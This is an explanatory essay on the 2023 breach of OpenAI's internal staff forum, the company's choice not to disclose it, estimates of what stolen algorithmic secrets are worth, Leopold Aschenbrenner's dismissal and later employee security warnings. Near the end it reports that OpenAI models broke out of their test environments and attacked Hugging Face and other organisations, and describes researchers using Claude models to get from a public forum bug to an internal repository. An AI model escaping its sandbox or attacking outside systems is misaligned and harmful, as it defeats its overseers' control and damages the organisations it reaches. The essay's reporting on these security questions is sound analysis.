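# The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum and the incentives of AI companies to disclose

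## What happened in the 2023 breach, and how do we know?

In early 2023 an intruder got into the staff messaging systems of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and took details of how it designs its AI from an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and its board of directors, but not the public or law enforcement. Outsiders learned of the breach on 4 July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, about fifteen months after OpenAI had told its staff.

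Almost everything known about the breach comes from that one article and a few sentences OpenAI's spokespeople gave reporters at the time. Other newspapers reprinted the Times article, including the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, which ran it in full as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The article's main sources are two anonymous people "familiar with the incident".

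### OpenAI and its secrets in early 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which came to own and control a for-profit company (Fortune, 2024). The nonprofit's board therefore had authority over the executives who ran the business. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and helped supply the computing power (Fortune, 2023). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, months before the breach. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board learned of the launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). If Toner is right, OpenAI's executives did not always tell the board about important events.

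An AI company holds several things a thief might want. The best known are its model weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training to reduce the model's errors as it processes huge amounts of text. Anyone who copies the finished weights and has suitable hardware can run the model. The company also holds source code, the programs that prepare the data, train the model and serve it to customers. A thief with the training code but no weights would still have to pay for the training.

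Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models, are harder to protect. They include which design changes improved results and which promising ideas failed. An engineer can remember these secrets or reveal them in a chat thread, and a thief can take them without access to any weights. Customer data differs from both because its loss harms users directly, and laws that require companies to report breaches mainly cover this kind of data.

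Staff messages can contain a little of all this except the weights, which are far too large to paste into a chat. At OpenAI, they may have contained a considerable amount of technical information. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites five people who said that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. They also said that most of OpenAI's code was in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it held much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one did not contain model weights.

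These accounts do not establish what the 2023 intruder could reach. The five people described past practice without linking it to the time of the breach, and the Times did not name the forum's software. But the accounts do make it hard to assume that a break-in confined to messages exposed only gossip.

### From the intrusion to the newspaper

The Times dated the intrusion only to "early last year" (early 2023). Executives told employees about it at an all-staff meeting in OpenAI's San Francisco offices in April 2023, so the intruder had access at some point between January and April. Executives also informed the board. Nobody has reported the exact date, but OpenAI later said this was also in 2023.

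Fourteen months after the staff meeting, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, seemed to mention the breach in public. He was speaking in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, which SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) dates to 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner said that he had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security, that "a major security incident" occurred a few weeks later, and that the incident led him to send the memo to some board members. He did not describe the incident, but the Times took the remark as an allusion to the theft from the forum.

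The order of events makes that identification doubtful. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company had dealt with the forum breach and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, an incident that followed a memo he wrote as an employee was a different one, unless he was speaking loosely and meant that he heard about the breach after the memo. According to a correction in a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item once linked at that point in the conversation was not the incident Aschenbrenner had in mind, but the footnote identifies neither the item nor the incident. The interview is therefore weak corroboration for the breach and may be unrelated to it.

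The story spread quickly after 4 July, and OpenAI answered some reporters. Dey and Timsina, writing for Reuters, got no immediate reply. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, quoted an email in which a spokesperson said that OpenAI had told its board and employees the year before, and that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". The company gave Fox Business a nearly identical statement for *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, with "security issue" in place of "issue". It gave Business Insider more detail for *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024), saying that the hacker was a private individual without government affiliation and that the breach had not affected any source code repositories.

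### Whom OpenAI told

OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach, but not law enforcement or the public.

| Audience | Did OpenAI tell them? | Reason reported for the choice | Who vouches for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Yes, in April 2023 | None | Two anonymous people; OpenAI confirms the year |
| Board | Yes, in 2023, exact date unknown | None | Two anonymous people; OpenAI confirms the year |
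| Law enforcement | No | None in the Times; other outlets inferred one | The Times, without citing a source |
| Public | No | The intruder took no information about customers or partners | Two anonymous people |

The original Times article does not explain why OpenAI did not tell law enforcement about the breach, though many readers will have seen an explanation elsewhere. The Times reported that executives saw no threat to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to any foreign state. In the next sentence, it reported that the company did not inform the FBI or any other agency, but it did not present the executives' assessment as the reason. Jackson joined the two statements with "because" and attributed the result to the Times's sources. Fox Business likewise reported that the executives' assessment had led them not to notify the authorities.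 SecurityWeek combined this explanation with the point about customer data and presented both as OpenAI's own reasons for telling neither the public nor the FBI.

This inference is natural and may be correct, but it remains an inference. A theft by a private individual is also a crime that a company can report, and there is no record of an OpenAI executive explaining why the company did not report this one. Whether the law required OpenAI to report anything is a separate question.

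According to the two people, executives kept the breach inside the company because the intruder had taken information that belonged to OpenAI and nothing about customers or partners. By that test, the company would keep a theft of its own designs private, however valuable they were.

### How well the claims stand up

OpenAI has confirmed on the record that there was an incident, that it told its board and employees about it in 2023, and that it fixed something afterwards. Bourgeois disputed Aschenbrenner's "characterizations of our security, notably this incident", which concedes that the breach took place but disagrees about what it meant.

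The two anonymous people are the only source for the forum as the place of the theft, the April meeting, and the executives' reason for not going public. They also said that the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. OpenAI gave Business Insider a similar but narrower assurance about its source code repositories. Neither statement mentions model weights by name, though weights would surely count as part of the systems that house a company's AI.

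The Times's two sources may not amount to independent confirmation. The Times did not say whether they were current or former employees, or how they knew about the breach. If both attended the April 2023 meeting, they could accurately report what executives said there without knowing firsthand how far the intruder got. All the reassuring details would then come from OpenAI's management. SecurityWeek called the breach relatively insignificant but acknowledged in the same sentence that this assumed it was no worse than the company had told its staff.

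That assumption may be sound, because executives would take a risk by playing down the breach to a company of engineers, some of whom run the systems in question. But no outside investigator has published findings on the breach, so we can't check the assumption.

### Errors in later coverage

The most common mistake in coverage of the breach is the date. OpenAI executives told staff about it in April 2023, but Newser put the hacker's access in that month, and IoT World Today's *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken* refers to an "April 2023 breach". Verdict said the executives found out in April, which no source supports. They knew by April, and could have known for weeks. Heise's *Attackers were able to read internal chats at OpenAI*, published in 2024, placed the attack "at the beginning of the year", which is a year too late.

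Other errors concern who was involved and who knew. The Times article describes a single hacker, but *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) refers to "offenders", and Jackson and Business Insider both refer to "hackers". Business Insider also said that OpenAI "never mentioned it to anyone", although the staff and the board both knew, and it described Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, as a former board member.

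Some news coverage garbles or omits the board's role. Fox Business reported that executives informed the board at the all-hands meeting, but the Times mentioned only employees in connection with that meeting. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a shortened version of the Times article, leaves out the notice to the board. It also cuts the end of Bourgeois's statement, including the remark that the breach happened before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, so anyone relying on that version would miss the problem with the podcast.

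GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* makes a subtler change by stating as fact that the hacker was "a private individual". The Times reported only that executives believed this.

### What OpenAI has not made public

The executives' belief was an attribution, a judgment of who carried out an intrusion and for whom. The phrase "private individual" mainly describes who the hacker was. As for whom the hacker worked for, the Times reported only that there were no known ties to a foreign government, which is an absence of evidence. Business Insider later relayed OpenAI's position without the word "known", saying that the hacker had no government affiliation. The company may have learned more in the meantime, or someone may have dropped the word for brevity.

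The distinction matters in practice because states sometimes use outsiders for this work. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that "state-backed cybercrime groups and mercenaries" were aggressively targeting AI companies. A mercenary can look like a private individual until investigators find out who hired them. OpenAI has never said what it based its judgment on. It may have identified the person, or it may only have found no signs of a government's involvement. Because the company did not go to the FBI, the bureau had no report from OpenAI to compare with what it knew about foreign hackers.

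It is also unclear how the intruder got in. The "underlying issue" that OpenAI fixed could have been a flaw in the messaging software, a stolen password or a forum open to too many accounts. Without knowing which it was, we can't judge whether a better-equipped attacker could have gone further. OpenAI also hasn't said how it noticed the intruder.

OpenAI also has not said how long the access lasted. The reported dates are consistent with either a single afternoon or two months. In an afternoon, an intruder could have copied the threads at the top of the forum, but two months would also have allowed time to search the archive for particular topics and follow research as it developed.

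According to the Times, which still has the most specific published description of what was taken, the intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's AI technologies from staff discussions. A photo caption in The Star adds that the discussions involved researchers and other employees and did not expose the code behind OpenAI's systems. Nobody has reported which models the discussions covered, how many posts the intruder copied, or whether the posts explained methods in enough detail for another laboratory to use them.

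## How much could the stolen discussions have been worth to a rival?

The intruder took information about how OpenAI designs its models, and its value depends on who has it. A lone hacker without a data centre could have done little with it except sell it, but a well-funded laboratory that trailed OpenAI could have saved computing power and months of failed experiments. Published estimates of how fast AI methods improve give a rough upper limit on that saving. The actual figure could be lower, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its research the forum threads contained.

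### The case that the loss was minor

No one has reported that the intruder took model weights, source code or customer data. A rival with only the discussions would still have had to collect data, write the training code, find the chips and pay for the training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a figure of $78 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

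Few people also considered the models of the time dangerous. According to the Times article that The Star reprinted, studies by OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines, and Meta was giving its designs away. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper in June 2024 that someone else owning Anthropic's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society. She added that it might help a bad actor "down the road", but that this was "really speculative".

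This view was about the models of mid-2024 and the harm they could do to the public. A theft that does the public no harm can still be worth a great deal to a competitor. The argument also applies better to weights than to methods. Stolen weights stay roughly as capable as they were when taken, but someone who learns a better way to train can use it on later models too. Amodei's second remark is consistent with this.

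A better reason to think the loss was small is that rivals already knew much of what OpenAI knew. Leopold Aschenbrenner considers such thefts very serious, but he concedes in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that "everything was published" until a couple of years earlier. That work included the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the Chinchilla scaling laws (a 2022 finding about how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data).

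Secrets also lose value over time. In July 2023, three months after OpenAI told its staff about the breach, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an article on GPT-4's architecture, training data and costs, which RAND later cited for a rumoured figure. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Nobody has reported which kind the intruder found.

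### Aschenbrenner's case that methods matter most

In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that companies had to protect their algorithmic secrets years before they needed the same security for their weights. GPT-4's weights would soon be out of date, and a foreign laboratory that stole them without the training methods would gain little. But researchers were already working out the methods for much stronger models, and anyone who copied those methods could build them too.

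His estimate of what the secrets are worth rests on the idea of effective compute. Suppose a better training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation. Each chip now does the work of three, so the laboratory's effective compute has tripled although it has bought nothing. In Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner put the rate of improvement at about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half of one is the square root of ten:

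- one year's progress: 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the compute
- two years' progress: 10^1, or 10 times
- four years' progress: 10^2, or 100 times

A rival whose methods were one year behind OpenAI's would have had to spend about $250 million to match GPT-4's $78 million training run. A rival two years behind would have needed $780 million. Learning the missing methods would have saved the difference.

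Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to gain a lead equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute, or two to four years of progress at his estimated rate. He compared this with US export controls on Nvidia's chips, which he guessed raised computing costs for Chinese laboratories about threefold. On those figures, stealing one year's secrets would offset the effect of the controls.

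The arithmetic is correct, but the result applies only if the thief gets everything learned in the year and knew none of it before. If the thief gains only a fraction *f* of a year's progress, measured in orders of magnitude, the multiplier is 10^(0.5*f*). With half the year's progress it is 1.8, and with a quarter it is 1.3.

The tenfold figure is also a forecast about later secrets, and it is hard to apply to early 2023. If progress ran at half an order of magnitude a year, the forum would have had to hold two years of progress unknown to outsiders to be worth ten times the compute. Aschenbrenner himself says that laboratories were still publishing nearly everything for much of that time. A figure below three seems more likely for the 2023 theft, unless progress was much faster than he thought.

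### Later estimates of the rate

Progress may have been faster. Aschenbrenner took his rate from two studies, one of image recognition between 2012 and 2021 and one of language models between 2012 and 2023. The second, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain in efficiency of about 2.8 times a year. He reported both studies fairly and warned that the language-model figure had wider error bars.

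Most estimates since then have been as high or higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. Anson Ho, the first author of Epoch AI's original study, reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and made a best guess of ten. Ho also lists a 2025 estimate of six, which matches the work in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As a check, that paper looked for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The median saving was about tenfold a year, but the results ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper called the method "quite unreliable".

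| Estimate | Compute multiplier for a one-year lead | For a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | About 3 | 10 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 4 to 36 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6 | 36 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 100 |
| Epoch AI, 80% interval | 2 to 50 | 4 to 2,500 |

Aschenbrenner's figure is therefore towards the low end. But all these numbers measure how fast methods improve, and a thief gains only from the improvements that are secret.

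Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They compared the training compute of 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared across the field, which a typical developer got without stealing anything, cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period. The midpoints of those parts are a little over a year and a half apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.4 per year, close to Aschenbrenner's rate.

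Mertens and colleagues also found lasting differences between companies. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. These advantages mattered most for smaller models. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. A company's advantage, as they define it, can come from good datasets and skilled engineers as well as from methods, so a thief could not get all of it from a chat log.

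Two further findings suggest the forum was worth less to a rival. In the experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch from an older design to the Transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the Chinchilla finding accounted for most of the rest. Both were public before the breach. Ho adds that much of the measured progress may come from better training data. A rival that learned from the forum how to clean data would still have had to clean its own.

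In the same experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the older design grew from about 6 times to 26 times when the training runs were thirty times larger. If other methods behave like this, the same stolen idea could be worth much more to a laboratory with a large data centre than to one with a few machines. But the evidence for frontier models is thin, because the researchers had to extrapolate from runs many thousands of times smaller.

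### Why security experts concentrated on weights

RAND's 2024 report, which Aschenbrenner recommended as the best public resource on defending an AI company against states, covers only the theft of weights, partly because of the risk it poses. The weights are the product of all the compute, data and methods that went into a model, so a thief who has them can skip those costs. The thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process.

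The other reason was that weights are easier to protect than the architecture. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so they are hard to copy unnoticed, and few people need to read them in full. The architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many more employees need to know it.

Weights are a more feasible place to start, but that does not make methods less valuable. RAND left architecture, training data and source code outside its report's scope, while calling their confidentiality crucial to overall security. A company could have secured its weights perfectly and still had its forum discussions stolen. OpenAI's public statements also emphasized weights. In October 2023, half a year after the staff meeting, the company said it was investing in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI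 are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It mentioned source code and "other sensitive information" only in passing.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared stealing a model's weights with stealing the methods used to build it, based on what the thief can do next. A thief with the weights has one working model immediately, while a thief with the methods can use them to build many. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards. The rival would have needed the compute, data and engineers to use the idea, and a thief without them would have had to find a buyer.

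The study also fits what happened at OpenAI. It lists chat logs among the poorly protected places where copies of research collect, and it found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. Some of the best ideas fit into a short conversation. The study is the most detailed on the subject, but it does not try to estimate the damage from any particular theft, including the one at OpenAI.

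### If one person could get in, could a state?

News of the breach made some OpenAI employees fear that China could steal the company's technology. Presumably they reasoned that if a private individual could get into the messaging systems, a foreign intelligence service could too.

That step is large on RAND's five-grade scale of attackers. The lowest grade is roughly one person with some professional skill, a few days and up to $1,000. The fourth is roughly 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, and RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 such operations a year. Attackers of the fourth grade can also enter any system that one of the lowest grade can. If OpenAI's intruder was an amateur, any capable state that tried could have read the forum in early 2023.

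A capable state could probably have read the forum anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that keeping out attackers at the fourth grade of capability takes measures such as networks cut off from the internet and separate encryption for each research area. An online forum for staff discussion is unlikely to have had them. The breach was therefore more informative about weaker attackers, because it suggested that people without government backing could get in. A company can reasonably hope to keep most of those people out with ordinary precautions.

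The inference does not extend to the systems where OpenAI kept its weights, which may have had much better defences. It also does not show that a state stole anything. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. A break-in by someone else is not evidence for that. The lack of any known state theft is only weak evidence against it, since a skilled intruder is harder to notice.

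This also depends on who the intruder was. "Private individual" describes a person's employment, not their skill. It could mean a teenager with a stolen password or an expert who had bought an unpublished software flaw, for which the 2026 study gives prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million. It could even mean a disgruntled employee, and RAND puts insiders in the third grade alongside criminal syndicates. A break-in by a teenager would be a sign of weak defences, but an expert might have got into a well-defended company.

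OpenAI's executives and its worried employees both relied on the belief that the hacker did not work for a government. The executives concluded that the breach was no threat to national security, while the employees could conclude that the defences were poor. If the belief was wrong, a state had already got in, and the employees would still be right about the defences, but for a different reason. Outsiders cannot rule this out without OpenAI's evidence.

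## What did OpenAI staff dispute, and why was Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed?

The employees who feared China after the April 2023 meeting also questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. According to the Times article in The Star, news of the breach exposed divisions among the staff over the risks of AI. The two arguments were connected, because an employee who expected AI to remain a tool for work and research could see the theft from the internal forum as a business loss, while anyone who expected it to shift the balance of power between countries within a few years would want far stronger defences soon.

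Leopold Aschenbrenner pressed his security concerns with colleagues, managers and eventually members of the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says a memo he wrote about security was a major reason. OpenAI's official reason was leaking, and the company says his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

Nobody has named the employees who voiced fears in April 2023. Aschenbrenner was probably not one of them, because OpenAI says it had dealt with the breach before he joined.

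### The memo and the board

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19 and worked for a foundation tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports mixed accounts of him from former colleagues. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, recalled that Aschenbrenner immediately took responsibility for pushing Aaronson's stalled proposal to mark ChatGPT's output as machine-written. An OpenAI researcher remembered him as willing to anger senior people "to a degree I found alarming".

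Security was not the superalignment team's job, but Aschenbrenner told Patel that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful. After the security incident a few weeks later, which he has never identified, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

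Aschenbrenner said the company's leaders made it clear within days that they were very unhappy, apparently because board members had started pressing them about security. The human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said someone from the department also told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

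By this account, managers had accepted the memo while it stayed among them, so the formal warning was about sharing it with the board, while the remark about racism was a separate objection to its content. In defence of the warning, Patel suggested that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. A company might reasonably want managers to see a complaint first, so that they can correct errors and tell the board what they are already doing. But OpenAI's board had authority over its executives, and directors cannot check what they are told about security if they hear about it only from the people responsible for it.

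The remark about racism is harder to assess because Aschenbrenner is the only source for it. Concerns about excluding foreign workers could help explain it. The Times noted that federal and California law prevent OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, and policy researchers have warned that excluding foreign talent could slow American AI considerably. Someone in human resources may have read a memo about Chinese espionage as an accusation against Chinese colleagues. But OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, later acknowledged to the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and that this came with some risks it had to figure out.

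Aschenbrenner conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic. He said OpenAI had promoted him a few months before dismissing him, with a glowing comment from Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. He did not date the warning, so it is unclear whether the promotion came before or after it. If it came after, at least some of OpenAI's leaders still thought well of him despite the memo.

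### The dismissal

News that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, came out in April 2024 in Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, which cited a person with knowledge of the matter. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* added that OpenAI dismissed them after an internal investigation, and that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

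Aschenbrenner described the investigation to Patel two months later. He said it began with a conversation with a lawyer that quickly turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how much security advanced AI would need and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked about the superalignment team's loyalty to the company and what Aschenbrenner had done during "the board events".

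In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then reinstated him. Aschenbrenner was one of very few employees who did not sign a letter calling for Altman's return. He thought the board should probably resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. Sutskever, his ally, had reportedly played a key part in the attempt to remove Altman before changing sides. The company's leaders may therefore have had a reason to distrust Aschenbrenner that was unrelated to security or leaks. He told the Times that his dismissal was politically motivated.

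After the interview, investigators spoke to a couple of Aschenbrenner's colleagues and searched his files and messages. They found a document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He described it as a day's brainstorming about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can do. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. The document still contained a link to internal slides, but the outside researchers could not open them.

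Aschenbrenner said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He did not think this was sensitive, because OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment project a four-year horizon a couple of months before he wrote the document. The two statements are similar, but a company can set a four-year deadline for research without saying that it expects AGI by then. OpenAI could have had a reason to keep its planning date private, although Aschenbrenner says that Altman often talked about such dates in public.

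Aschenbrenner said OpenAI also made lesser accusations. One was that he had been unforthcoming, because he did not at first remember who had received the document. He replied that it was more than six months old and that he had shared it openly from his work account. Another was that he had discussed policy with outsiders in a way the company disliked, including telling someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project. OpenAI also cited a private message he had sent a colleague months earlier.

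Aschenbrenner's most serious claim is that the security memo contributed to his dismissal. He first told Patel that OpenAI had made it "very explicit" that the memo was a major reason. When Patel asked him to clarify, he said more narrowly that the document was the alleged leak, and that the earlier warning about the memo was why he got "a firing and not a warning".

### Where the accounts conflict

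OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Almost all the known details of the case against him come from Aschenbrenner himself.

| Question | Aschenbrenner's account | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
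| Why did OpenAI dismiss him? | It cited a leak, which he considers harmless | He leaked internal information |
| Did the security memo matter? | Yes, the warning over it led to a harsher penalty | His concerns did not lead to the dismissal |
| What did he leak? | A brainstorming document without its sensitive parts | No known public statement |
| Did others share such documents? | Yes, all the time | No known public statement |
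| Did he cooperate with investigators? | Yes, but he forgot who had received the document | No known public statement |

OpenAI's account and Aschenbrenner's could both be true. OpenAI may have dismissed him for leaking the document, but only because it had already warned him over his memo to the board. If the leak would have earned only a warning as a first offence, he would have kept his job had he never written the memo.

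Bourgeois's denial fits this version only if she was separating his concerns from the way he raised them. OpenAI may have welcomed the memo but considered sending it to directors misconduct. Goldman's paraphrase of the company's position makes this reading less likely because it covers concerns he raised "including to the board", though those words are Goldman's, not the spokesperson's. If OpenAI meant that the memo and the warning had no effect on the penalty, its position contradicts what Aschenbrenner says he was told when he was dismissed.

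Some coverage made the conflict look sharper. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* mentions the alleged leak in the article but not in the headline. Goldman wrote that Aschenbrenner considered the memo "the real reason" for his dismissal, which goes further than Aschenbrenner's clarification to Patel.

There is some evidence for each side. OpenAI dismissed Izmailov at the same time as Aschenbrenner, also for alleged leaking, and nobody has reported that Izmailov had written to the board about security. That suggests the company might dismiss someone for a leak alone, but what Izmailov supposedly leaked may have been much more serious. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since dismissed three more people over alleged mishandling of confidential information.

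Some colleagues also considered Aschenbrenner careless with secrets. Two people told Goldman that at a holiday party they had heard him tell the head of another AI company how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men deny it through spokespeople, and Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal.

Aschenbrenner's account is more credible because he described the accusations in detail, including ones that reflected badly on him. He also says he turned down almost $1 million in equity because accepting it meant signing a non-disclosure agreement. But he gave the interview while launching his essays and his investment firm, so he had an interest in being believed. He said a few dozen former colleagues found the dismissal "insane", but they had presumably heard about it from him.

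The most likely explanation is that the document gave OpenAI grounds to discipline Aschenbrenner and the warning over the memo made the penalty worse. This is the more careful version of his account, and OpenAI's statement does not clearly rule it out. It is less certain whether the company was already looking for a reason to dismiss him. The questions about loyalty suggest it might have been, but he is the only source for those too.

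A few records could settle most of this, but none are public. The written warning would show whether OpenAI objected to the memo's content or to its recipients, and notes from the dismissal meeting would show whether anyone mentioned the memo. The document as he sent it would show how much he had removed. To test his claim that such sharing was normal, an outsider would also need to know how OpenAI treated other researchers who sent drafts outside the company, which is not public either.

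### Other employees' warnings

Other OpenAI employees had complained about security before Aschenbrenner did. Five people told Reuters, in a November 2026 story that AsiaOne published, that employees took security concerns to top executives and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and therefore before the forum breach. Some came away thinking that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

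The employees had argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Their reasons included the shared code repository and the research notes on Slack and GitHub. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer speaking under his own name, also described a central code repository and heavy use of Slack, according to Dataconomy. He called the repository "a bit of a dumping ground", but he was complaining about failures and slow processing rather than the risk of espionage.

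Reuters noted that the repository was dense and complicated enough to deter some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search through that much code. Outside researchers showed in 2026 that the worry about access was realistic. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that they used Anthropic's Claude models to get from a bug in OpenAI's public community forum to its internal repository in under 72 hours, and stopped there without reading the source code.

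Three of Reuters's sources also said that researchers' changes to the internal tools OpenAI uses to test its models did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI: Reuters reveals internal security alerts* (2026). A flaw in a test environment can allow an intruder to gain access or a model to escape.

The New York Times saw emails in which two other employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's reprint of the Times article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging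 Face and other organisations.

The executives replied to the emails and gave a reason, so "ignored" is not quite accurate. The article also does not establish that closer monitoring would have prevented the attacks. But the emails are valuable evidence because the employees wrote them before anything had gone wrong. Most other accounts of warnings at OpenAI rely on what people remembered afterwards.

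Independent security researchers also told the Times that, more than three years after the forum breach, they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. Other flaws would have exposed the company's code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers said that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports.

Several people who had worked at OpenAI, or knew its practices, had reached a view of its security similar to Aschenbrenner's, some of them before he arrived. This makes his memo look less eccentric, but it doesn't corroborate his account of his dismissal, because neither investigation covered what OpenAI told him that day.

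### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI disputes that it neglected the problem. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Knight had told the Times in 2024 that the company began investing in security "years before ChatGPT". Responding to the Times's later investigation, the company cited its commitment to safety and to prompt action on reported flaws, according to a machine-generated summary in The Straits Times (2026), which also ran the article.

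Besides its assurances about separate repositories and model weights, OpenAI said that it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters's five sources agreed. The company also said that it now reviews its internal testing tools periodically.

These answers mostly describe the present, but the complaints go back to 2022. If OpenAI has since restricted access and started regular reviews, the employees may have been right at the time. The assurance about weights also does not cover the research notes that worried them.

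OpenAI then made a much larger effort in 2026. According to one of Reuters's sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. OpenAI described a more temporary effort, a "sprint" to find and fix weaknesses in which 25 per cent of its product engineers had taken part, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* says that the company called an internal "code red" and mobilised more than 250 people across hundreds of systems.

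These probably describe the same effort. OpenAI attributed the code red to new models that let it examine its own systems more deeply. That is plausible, because the same models would also help attackers. But the company must also have found a lot of work to do. On 2 November, the day before Reuters published its story, OpenAI announced another sprint with outside researchers and promised to more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws.

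### Speed against security

Employees and executives both described a choice between speed and security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. The executives who answered the two employees' emails prioritized the release date. Aschenbrenner said managers always called security their top priority but did not treat it as one when basic measures required serious resources.

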